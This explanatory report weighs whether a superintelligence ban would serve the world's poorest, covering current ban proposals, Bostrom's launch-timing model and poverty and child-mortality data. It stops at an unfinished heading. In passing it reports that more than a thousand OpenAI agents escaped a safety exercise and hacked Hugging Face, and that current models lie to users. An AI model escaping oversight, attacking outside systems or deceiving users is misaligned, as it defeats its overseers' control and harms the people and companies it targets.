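# Whether banning superintelligence serves the interests of the global poor

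## What a ban would prohibit and who the global poor are

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that substantially outperforms humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most researchers expect to come first, is AI that matches humans at most of these tasks. Several large companies are trying to build both. Since October 2025, scientists, campaigners and legislators have responded by proposing a ban, which would legally prohibit developing superintelligence, either permanently or until stated conditions are met.

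Most of the argument about a ban concerns humanity as a whole, but people who claim to speak for the world's poorest disagree about whether a ban would serve them. Opponents of a ban point out that poor people die younger than rich people and live with more hardship, so a delay would harm them most if superintelligence would cure diseases and make goods cheap. Supporters point out that poor people have almost no say over the risk, little protection if machines replace their labour, and no power over whoever ends up controlling the machines.

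Some people support a ban and also see great promise in AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed a call for a ban while saying that AI offers "extraordinary promise to advance human rights, tackle inequality, and protect our planet" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Her position makes sense if AI short of superintelligence can deliver most of that promise but is weaker otherwise, so much depends on which AI a ban would leave lawful.

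### The proposals

Robinson signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, launched in October 2025. In one sentence, it calls for a prohibition until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said this was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the safety condition better than the public support condition, since a technology can be safe and still unpopular. Neither condition concerns who benefits, so a superintelligence that scientists trusted and voters in rich countries liked could satisfy both without ever doing anything for a village in Chad.

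A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty to show what such a prohibition might look like. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty's main tool is a cap on the computation used to train an AI model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The treaty would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence, but existing AI could stay in use. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist, and that it "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities".

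In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill, not yet numbered, on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

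In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, and the government declined, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the text, and bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* pointed out. Sobel has argued for the ban on national security grounds. The government has since moved slightly towards the bill's supporters, but only by stating a principle that prohibits nothing by itself. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

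The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence, not ban it. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reported that the group's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay its arrival until 2040. They recommend a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries keep working towards superintelligence, but slowly and openly.

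| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | Until both conditions hold | Not specified |
| Draft international agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Until development is safe, "potentially decades" | Worldwide |
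| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | Permanently | United States, which would then seek agreements abroad |
| Sobel's bill, in ControlAI's draft | AI that could defeat the British state, and automated AI research | No end date | United Kingdom, which would then seek a treaty |
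| AI Futures Project's slowdown | Nothing outright | Superintelligence arrives in about 2040 | All major powers |

How long a ban lasts matters to poor people as much as what it prohibits. A delay to 2040 would withhold superintelligence from people who die in the next thirteen years or so, while a permanent ban would withhold it from everyone now alive and everyone born later. The Statement could lead to either, because it doesn't specify who would judge when a consensus is broad enough or public support strong enough.

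### How far the definitions reach

Permitted AI is any AI that remains legal under a given ban, such as existing models and specialised systems. A ban deprives poor people only of the benefits that permitted AI cannot provide, so how much they lose depends largely on which systems the ban prohibits.

In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko recommended a five-level scale from Google DeepMind as the best available definition. AI at the lowest level is about as able as an unskilled person, and AI at the highest outperforms every human being. In everyday use, "superintelligence" means the highest level. The Statement's definition is close to this, and Scher and colleagues set the bar a step higher, at AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks".

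The American bill sets a much lower threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what most writers mean by AGI, and AGI may already be here. Axios reported that OpenAI released a model named Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify. Read literally, the bill might make Astra illegal, and the new department would have to supervise its destruction.

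The sponsors probably intend something narrower. Sanders described the target as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", and his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But according to Roll Call, the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans. Scher and colleagues note that current models lie to their users. A nurse in rural Malawi who consults a leading American model by phone would lose nothing she has today under the narrow reading, but would lose access to the model under the broad one.

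Sobel's bill is based on a different idea of superintelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind it, defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Under that definition alone, a model could outperform every medical researcher and remain legal if it posed no such threat.

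Other clauses broaden the ban by treating work designed to materially improve certain "precursor skills" as a step towards superintelligence. One of those skills is breaking into computer systems without meaningful human direction. Models have already shown some of that skill. In 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. Since a model that writes better software will often be better at attacking software too, the clause could restrict much general progress in AI. The draft also rules out the defence that the work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind", so a laboratory that deliberately built a forbidden system to find a malaria vaccine would still be guilty.

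Inspectors can count computation more easily than they can judge intelligence, which is an advantage of the treaty's cap. The cap is also strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, four and five times the limit. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train a successor with that much computation. Because the treaty leaves existing AI in place, how much the poor would lose also depends on when it takes effect. The later it started, the more capable the permitted AI would be.

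### Who the global poor are

The World Bank (2026) counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day in 2021 purchasing power parity terms, which adjust for price differences between countries. By that measure, 824 million people, 10.1 per cent of the world's population, were extremely poor in 2024, and the Bank projects 9.8 per cent for 2026. The Bank's flagship report for 2026 gives a figure of 811 million, according to Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), a Peruvian news report.

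For a family of six, the usual size of an extremely poor household, the extreme poverty line is $675 a month in 2026 prices, according to the World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed*. Most such families have far less. The average person in extreme poverty consumes about $1.95 a day, compared with a world average of $22, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*.

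Some scholars think the line is too low and want to add another that is ten or fifteen times as high. The Bank's economists reply that a line of $30 a day would shift attention, at the margin, towards countries like Slovakia and Hungary. For judging a superintelligence ban, the economists have the stronger argument, because about 80 per cent of the world lives on less than $30 a day, according to Our World in Data, a research publisher. A "global poor" that included all of these people would have interests hardly different from those of humanity as a whole.

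A cutoff of $3 a day is too narrow, however, because most people who left extreme poverty after 2000 rose only to between $3.00 and $8.30 a day, and a single crisis can push them back. This report therefore uses "the global poor" to mean people in or near extreme poverty, wherever they live. Their number depends on the upper limit chosen; 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day. The extremely poor and those just above them tend to live in different regions. In sub-Saharan Africa, 43 per cent of people are extremely poor. In South Asia, fewer than 2 per cent are, but more than 80 per cent live on between $3 and $10 a day.

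The interests of poor people can differ from those of poorer countries, meaning the states the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income. Even in sub-Saharan Africa, by the figure just given, 57 per cent of people live above the extreme poverty line, and those who govern are nearly always among them. A finance ministry may gain from a deal to host data centres that does nothing for landless labourers. A government may also lose influence abroad through a change that makes its poorest citizens healthier. Evidence about a state's gains or losses is relevant to its poor citizens only if those gains or losses reach them, for example through taxes, jobs or public services.

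Interests also differ from stated preferences. A person's interests are whatever makes their life go better over its whole course, including survival, health, income, freedom and their children's prospects. Stated preferences are what people tell pollsters or what governments tell conferences. They are evidence about interests, since people know their own lives, and many would add that the poor have a right to a say whatever the effect on their welfare. But someone who has never heard of superintelligence can still have a great deal at stake in it. Surveys also reach some populations more than others. In the poll that the Future of Life Institute published alongside the Statement, 64 per cent of respondents, all of them American, thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on its safety.

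### The world without a ban

A ban's effect on poor people is the difference between how their lives would go with it and without it. A fair estimate compares the ban that governments would probably enact with the world that would probably exist otherwise. Opponents can bias the estimate by comparing a real ban, with its gaps and delays, to a future in which superintelligence arrives safely and everyone shares the benefits, and supporters can bias it by comparing a perfect ban to the worst future that AI might bring.

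The outlook for the poor is not good even if AI changes nothing. Extreme poverty fell without superintelligence from about 60 per cent of the world's population in 1950 to 10 per cent in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. But the rate has barely moved since 2019, and the Bank expects the number of extremely poor people to rise over the coming decade if present trends continue. Dozens of countries have rates above 40 per cent, and the Bank calculates that they would need at least three generations to reach 3 per cent at the usual historical pace.

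Economic growth has done little for people still below the extreme poverty line of $3 a day. The World Bank found that average consumption has risen by about 70 per cent worldwide since 1990, but by only 10 per cent among the extremely poor. Part of the gap arises because anyone who rises above the line leaves the group, so the group's average can never exceed it. That does not explain why the average has fallen over the past decade. These figures suggest that waiting for superintelligence could harm the poorest, but they also give reason to doubt that the poorest would share in the gains of a richer world.

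AI would keep advancing without a ban. President Donald Trump describes AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. Governments might still tighten their rules without prohibiting anything. If the likely alternative to a ban were a slowdown like the one the AI Futures Project wants, superintelligence would arrive in about 2040, and a ban that ended in 2045 would delay it by about five years.

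A ban's effects on poor people also depend on how many countries it binds. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pact between those two countries without enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years. On those estimates, a purely national ban, even one meant to be permanent, would delay superintelligence only briefly, so poor people would lose few of its benefits and gain little protection from its dangers. A ban would have to bind nearly every country to have a large effect in either direction.

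### Measuring gains and losses

Much of the argument about delay and risk uses three tools from statistics and health economics. One is expected value, the sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a treatment with a 30 per cent chance of adding ten years to a life, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3 years.

The mortality hazard is a person's chance of dying within a given year. Someone whose hazard stays at 1 per cent has a 90 per cent chance of living through a ten-year delay (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), while at 2 per cent the chance is 82 per cent. Real hazards change with age and are higher for poor people than for rich people of the same age.

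A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, combines length of life with health. A year in full health counts as 1, so ten years in a condition that rates 0.6 count as 6. QALYs measure health but not income, so a healthy subsistence farmer and a healthy banker both score 1 for the year. Anyone who uses QALYs to judge a ban's effect on the poor therefore has to account for income separately or extend the scale to cover the quality of a life as a whole.

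## The argument that delay costs lives

The main argument against delaying superintelligence is that people die while the world waits. Its fullest statement comes from a philosopher who spent much of his career warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs that danger against the deaths that superintelligence might prevent, and finds that people alive today would often gain by accepting a large risk. His argument has five premises:

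1. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes.
2. A successful superintelligence would prevent most such deaths, and nothing else is likely to do so soon.
3. The people who count are those alive today.
4. A gamble is good for those people if it raises their life expectancy, adjusted for how good the years are.
5. Waiting makes superintelligence safer, but after some time the added safety saves fewer years of life than the wait itself costs.

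If all five are true, a ban that lasts beyond that time harms people now alive. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year and 620 million in ten years, so a long delay could do enormous harm. Bostrom counts only people alive today in order to see what follows from doing so. He does not oppose every ban, and he writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own.

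Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, while some writers compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease can expect to live several months without an operation, and the small daily risk of death adds up. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many years of better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die waiting. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called their book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, though later.

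### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People live to about 73 on average and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. Someone whose risk stayed at that level could expect to live about 1,400 years.

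Let P be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40, which means P < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

The break-even risk, at which the expected gain equals the expected loss, is therefore 97 per cent. That figure depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence cured many diseases but left people with 60 years to live instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, they would count as 120, and the break-even risk would rise to 67 per cent. This is one reason Bostrom thinks poor people, whose lives have more room to improve, should want an earlier launch than rich people.

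### How long to wait

A temporary ban offers a third choice, launching later at a lower risk. Bostrom's timing model depends on three rates: the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (m₀), the yearly risk after a successful launch (m₁), and the proportional rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe (r).

Suppose that everyone waits a little longer, for a small fraction of a year, d. Each person gains the time d itself. The risk of catastrophe falls by r × P × d, and each unit of that risk is worth a whole life after success, 1/m₁ years. But each person also has a probability m₀ × d of dying during the wait and losing the chance of that long life, which is worth (1 − P)/m₁ years. Waiting pays as long as the gains exceed the loss:

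1 + rP/m₁ > m₀(1 − P)/m₁, which simplifies to P > (m₀ − m₁)/(r + m₀).

For people who have 40 years of life left and would have 1,400 after success, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives a threshold of 19 per cent, and people should wait until the risk has fallen that far. This takes about nine years from a starting risk of 50 per cent. For people with only 20 years left, m₀ is 1/20, the threshold rises to 33 per cent and the best wait falls to about four years.

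Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by half each year, the best wait is about four years, because the work is soon done. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk too little. Long waits make sense when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but real. At a starting risk of 99 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the best wait is more than 35 years. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore accept Bostrom's formula and still support a ban lasting decades.

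These results assume that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3 per cent, which makes a year of life a century away worth about a twentieth of a year now. He then adds risk aversion by counting each additional year for less than the one before, because few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them. The waits below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume safety progress of 10 per cent a year. The break-even risks follow from the paper's formulas.

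| Assumptions | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, and life twice as good after success | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

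Discounting cuts the break-even risk by more than half, because most of the benefit of a 1,400-year life lies centuries away, but it changes the best waiting times much less.

A simplification in the model has a larger effect on the waits. Bostrom spreads 40 years of remaining life evenly, which implies that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. The actual figure is about 0.76 per cent (62 million deaths a year in a population of more than 8 billion), because most people are young enough to be unlikely to die soon. Putting 0.76 per cent into the formula lengthens the nine-year wait to about 20 years. The true wait is somewhat shorter, because people's risk of death rises as they age, but it is still well above nine years. How much a delay harms poor people therefore depends on how many of them would die during it, which can't be worked out from their remaining life expectancy alone.

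The same correction can reverse the result for a ban that lasts until superintelligence is safe, as the Statement on Superintelligence demands. Suppose scientists would call it safe only once the risk fell to 1 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, that would take 37 years. In Bostrom's model, people would then have a life expectancy of about 570 years, compared with 700 if superintelligence were launched immediately. But in his model, 60 per cent of people now alive die during those 37 years. If a third died, which is closer to what current death rates imply, life expectancy under the ban would be about 950 years. A permanent ban does much worse, since it leaves everyone with 40 years unless some other technology extends their lives.

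### Whose lives count

Bostrom once reached nearly the opposite conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that delaying technology prevents a vast number of future lives, but that extinction would prevent far more. If civilisation could last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. On this view, the deaths of people alive today are a weak reason to hurry.

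Bostrom's new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who exist or will exist whatever is chosen. When he posted it on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, several readers attacked that restriction. Jan Kulveit argued that people alive today care about more than how long they live, and also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka argued that the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to risk extinction for a slim chance of immortality.

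Bostrom answered that he does not hold the person-affecting view, all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a correct, more complex view. He added that governments act more as if they served their current citizens than as if they served all possible future people equally. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but pointed out that this is far from being indifferent to extinction. Bostrom also argues that the effects of concern for relatives roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This argument counts only relatives who are already alive.

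Even slight concern for future generations makes the model's best wait before launch much longer. One reader reprogrammed Bostrom's basic model and supposed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the best wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch fell from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. Every wait in Bostrom's basic table grew by at least four years. The model's best date is therefore a weak guide to policy, because launching many years later only modestly reduces the life expectancy of people alive today and protects everyone after them.

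### Whether a longer life expectancy justifies the gamble

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, rejects the idea that a higher life expectancy makes the gamble acceptable. He predicts that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most would think the question was mad and would not accept 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. Häggström has no survey to support this, but Bostrom has none showing that people would accept such a bet. A defender of the gamble could reply that people misunderstand their own interests. Häggström calls that paternalism and does not think anyone may impose a large risk of death on everyone for their own good.

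He proposes informed consent as a condition. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. That rule would give poor people real power, since a 60 per cent majority would have to include some of the 3.7 billion people who live on less than $8.30 a day.

The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation and is the only one who dies if it fails, whereas a company that launches superintelligence makes the decision for billions of people who never agreed to it. Bostrom replied to a similar objection from Kulveit that analysing the tradeoffs can inform a decision no matter who ought to make it. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to know which way to push them. This reply is a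 fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not give anyone the right to act on the result.

Another reader compared taking a 97 per cent risk of extinction with killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. The model scores the two the same because, as Bostrom notes, P can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. Almost everyone would find the killing monstrous. Bostrom answered that he never called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it ignores how the gains are distributed and the declining value of extra years. He also argued that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match.

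His more cautious models do not produce the 97 per cent figure, but they still allow large risks. With risk aversion, a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the launch comes when the risk is still about 21 per cent. A person could think a one-in-five chance of killing everyone is a good bet for themselves and still think it wrong to take that bet on behalf of others.

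Some readers also pointed out that superintelligence could lead to something worse than death, since it might obey a few powerful people who use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's calculation counts a failed launch as zero further years of life, but a life of misery could count as less than zero. If failure counted as minus 1,400 good years, the break-even risk in the simplest model would fall from 97 to 49 per cent. Other readers thought servitude unlikely, since nobody would need human labour once machines could do everything better. That would remove an economic motive for servitude, but also one of the few kinds of bargaining power that poor people have.

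### When waiting makes AI safer

Waiting helps only if it makes AI safer than it would otherwise become. Companies already do safety research while they build more capable models, and some of that research needs the new models. A ban that froze AI at its current level could slow that research. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk falls at the same rate each year whatever developers do, so the model omits this effect.

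In a fuller model, he separates the years before AGI is ready from a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. Before AGI, he expects moderate progress on safety, because researchers cannot yet study AGI itself. Once they have it, they can test it, look for ways it fails and use it to help with their work. In his main scenarios, the risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and by 25 per cent over the next year, before progress slows sharply. Those 16 months would cut a 50 per cent risk to about 26 per cent.

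Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely. If AGI were available now, the best pause would be about 16 months at a starting risk of 20 or 50 per cent, and more than six years at 80 per cent. If AGI were ten years away and the starting risk were 50 per cent, the best plan could be to reach AGI at once, if possible, and then pause for the same 16 months. On this view, a ban that starts years before AGI wastes time that would be more useful later. But if today's best models are already close to AGI, as some people in the industry believe, Bostrom's reasoning supports a pause soon.

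*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives reasons to pause earlier. In its benchmark model of a rapid takeoff in AI capability, a month's pause at the start reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.117, which on the usual definition makes survival about 12 per cent more likely. The benefit of that first month would more than double if developers moved their research computing power into safety work. A pause that starts later helps less, and one that starts after about 16 months does more harm than good. By then, the models in use are already dangerous, so pausing prolongs people's exposure to them, and little future danger remains for new safety knowledge to prevent.

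The two models differ mainly in how much safety research improves when researchers have stronger AI. If it improves quickly enough, a late pause can be worth more even in the second model. Nobody has measured that improvement. Bostrom chose his rates of 70 and 25 per cent to illustrate the idea, so his advice to hurry towards AGI depends on a guess about how safety research on it would go.

He makes a better case for using evidence to decide when a pause ends. In one version of his model, nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is. Researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best policy is to launch soon if the system passes and keep working if it fails. This policy does better than any launch date fixed in advance, provided that those in charge act on the results. A ban that ends when a system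 passes safety tests has this advantage over both a permanent ban and a pause with a fixed end date.

### How a pause could go wrong

A well-run pause might help, but Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In several, the pause fails to stop development. Work might move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries. Governments might exempt their armed forces, which would make AI development more secretive and more destructive. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving, causing a dangerous jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended.

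A pause that succeeded in halting development could still do harm. It could become permanent if those in power kept finding reasons to extend it. Bostrom thinks this is likelier if young and healthy people make the decision, since they lose the least by waiting. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a system of control that gradually became totalitarian. A pause could cause a recession, or leave people exposed for longer to diseases, weapons and existing AI systems that a more advanced AI might have helped to control.

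The remaining failures are political. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept another. Badly written rules might burden useful applications without reducing the danger. If campaigners failed to win a pause and no disaster followed, the public might stop listening to them. Campaigning could also intensify competition between countries, push some activists towards violence, or lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers.

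One reader replied that many of these are descriptions of failed pauses, and are therefore reasons to design a pause well. On this view, a successful pause would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms, and would end only when scientists agreed that it was safe to continue. The reader added that policing large data centres need not be harder than policing nuclear material. Bostrom accepts that a failed campaign might do some good, for example by persuading governments to spend more on safety research.

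How a pause could fail depends on who imposes it. Bostrom most favours a pause in which a leading company uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leading companies are at most a few months apart, so such a pause would be short. A national moratorium could last longer, but with more risk that development moves abroad or into the armed forces. A tightly enforced international ban would prevent both, but if it lasted too long, development could not continue anywhere else.

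These risks differ between the current proposals. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, which should reduce the danger of a sudden leap when the treaty ends. The Sanders and Casar bill is meant to be permanent, an outcome Bostrom fears could happen by accident. Unless other countries followed, though, the bill would mainly change who built superintelligence.

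### Whether only superintelligence could save these lives

Each day of delay leads to as many deaths as Bostrom suggests only if nothing else would prevent them. Several readers objected that he never estimates how likely other medical advances are, though he does consider what would follow from one. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, they might do best to wait 50 years for superintelligence. Those 50 years would carry no more risk of death than ten years do now.

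Bostrom considers such a breakthrough possible but has seen little progress. He also doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new medicines must pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. The same doubt applies to superintelligence, but his model has everyone's risk of death fall as soon as a launch succeeds, with no time for trials, manufacturing or distribution, and no difference between rich and poor.

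His argument also has little bearing on deaths that doctors already know how to prevent. A child who dies of malaria today counts among the 170,000, but more money or better health services could have saved many such children with existing drugs, bed nets and vaccines. A ban on superintelligence would not stop anyone from providing these, or from using permitted AI to find better ones. Delay would therefore cause fewer deaths among poor people than the total number that occur during it.

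## What poor people would lose that permitted AI could not supply

A ban would deprive poor people only of the benefits of superintelligence that neither permitted AI nor known measures, such as vaccines, would give them. Suppose that 1,000 young children would die each year in a province if nothing improved. Known measures would save 200 of them, and permitted AI another 100. If superintelligence would raise the total saved to 700, a ban would lead to 400 more deaths a year.

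This calculation counts only the known measures that people will actually provide, which are fewer than those they could provide. A child whose clinic has run out of malaria drugs gains nothing from the drugs' existence. If she dies because nobody supplied them, and superintelligence would have, her death is a harm of the ban. So it matters why poor people still die of preventable causes, and whether more capable AI would change that.

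### Lack of invention and lack of provision

Some people die because nobody knows how to save them, and others because an existing remedy never reaches them.

Most young children who die today die for lack of proven, cheap measures and good health care. About 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, 2.3 million of them in their first month, according to the World Health Organization's (WHO's) *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). Complications of premature birth caused 36 per cent of newborn deaths, and complications during labour caused 21 per cent. Among children who had survived their first month, malaria was the largest single killer, causing 17 per cent of deaths. The leading infectious diseases cause 54 per cent of under-five deaths in sub-Saharan Africa but 9 per cent in Europe and Northern America, a gap that WHO attributes to unequal access to measures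 that work.

The pattern is similar when adults are included. In low-income countries, seven of the ten leading causes of death in 2023 were communicable, a category in which WHO includes malnutrition and deaths around childbirth, according to its *The top 10 causes of death* (2026). Pneumonia and other lower respiratory infections kill more than 350,000 people a year in these countries, with little change since 2000. Over the same period, deaths from HIV fell by 62 per cent and deaths from diarrhoea by about half, so provision can achieve a great deal when it happens. These figures are estimates, because most deaths worldwide go unregistered or lack a usable record of the cause, according to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026).

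Deaths that existing medical care could prevent are weak evidence that poor people need superintelligence. A woman in labour without a skilled midwife or a blood transfusion lacks two things that rich countries have had for generations. About 13,400 of the 170,000 people who die each day are children under five. They account for 8 per cent of deaths but a much larger share of the years of life lost, because a small child who dies loses several decades more than a pensioner does.

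Opponents of a ban can fairly reply that nobody is about to prevent all these preventable deaths. The decline in child mortality has slowed by more than 60 per cent since 2015, and donors are cutting their budgets. If current trends continue, 27.3 million children under five will die before 2030, according to UNICEF's *Looking ahead*. Meeting the United Nations target on time would save almost 8 million of them, leaving about 19 million deaths. More money for clinics, which supporters of a ban may propose, would help only if someone spent it.

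### New medicines and ageing

Some deaths in poorer countries do result from a lack of invention. Malaria parasites have become resistant to some drugs, which is one reason progress against the disease has slowed. Drug companies also have little reason to study illnesses whose victims cannot pay. Neglected tropical diseases account for roughly 12 per cent of the world's disease burden but less than 1 per cent of research spending, according to *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) by Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises donors.

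Permitted AI could find some of the missing drugs, since existing systems can predict protein shapes and screen chemical compounds. Rethink Priorities expects AI drug discovery to favour profitable diseases unless governments or donors pay companies to work on others. A company that owned a superintelligence would have the same incentives, but a small payment might change them if the superintelligence made research very cheap.

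Ageing is different, because no existing treatment stops it. It also matters more to poorer countries than it once did. In lower-middle-income countries, where many of the global poor live, deaths from heart disease, stroke and chronic lung disease have roughly doubled since 2000, and these are now the three leading causes of death. Existing medicine can postpone many of these deaths. In rich countries, deaths from heart disease have fallen by 18 per cent since 2000 and deaths from stroke by 26 per cent, even though the population has aged. But a child in Chad who survives malaria and reaches old age will probably still die of one of these diseases or of dementia.

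The share of superintelligence's benefit that known measures could replace depends heavily on whether superintelligence would cure ageing. Suppose that known measures, fully provided, would lengthen a poor person's remaining life from 35 years to 50. If superintelligence would cure ageing and lengthen it to the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, known measures would supply 15 of the 1,365 extra years, or about 1 per cent. If superintelligence would cure many diseases but not ageing, and lengthen it to 60 years, known measures would supply 15 of the 25 extra years, or 60 per cent.

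Discounting narrows the difference. In Bostrom's model, a life with a constant yearly risk of death m is worth 1/(0.03 + m) years at a discount rate of 3 per cent. The person's life is worth 17.1 years now, 20 years with known measures and 32.6 years with a cure for ageing. Known measures would supply 2.9 of the 15.5 extra years, or 19 per cent. A ban would still withhold most of the possible gain from a poor person with excellent health care, if a cure was coming and would reach her.

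### Field trials of present AI

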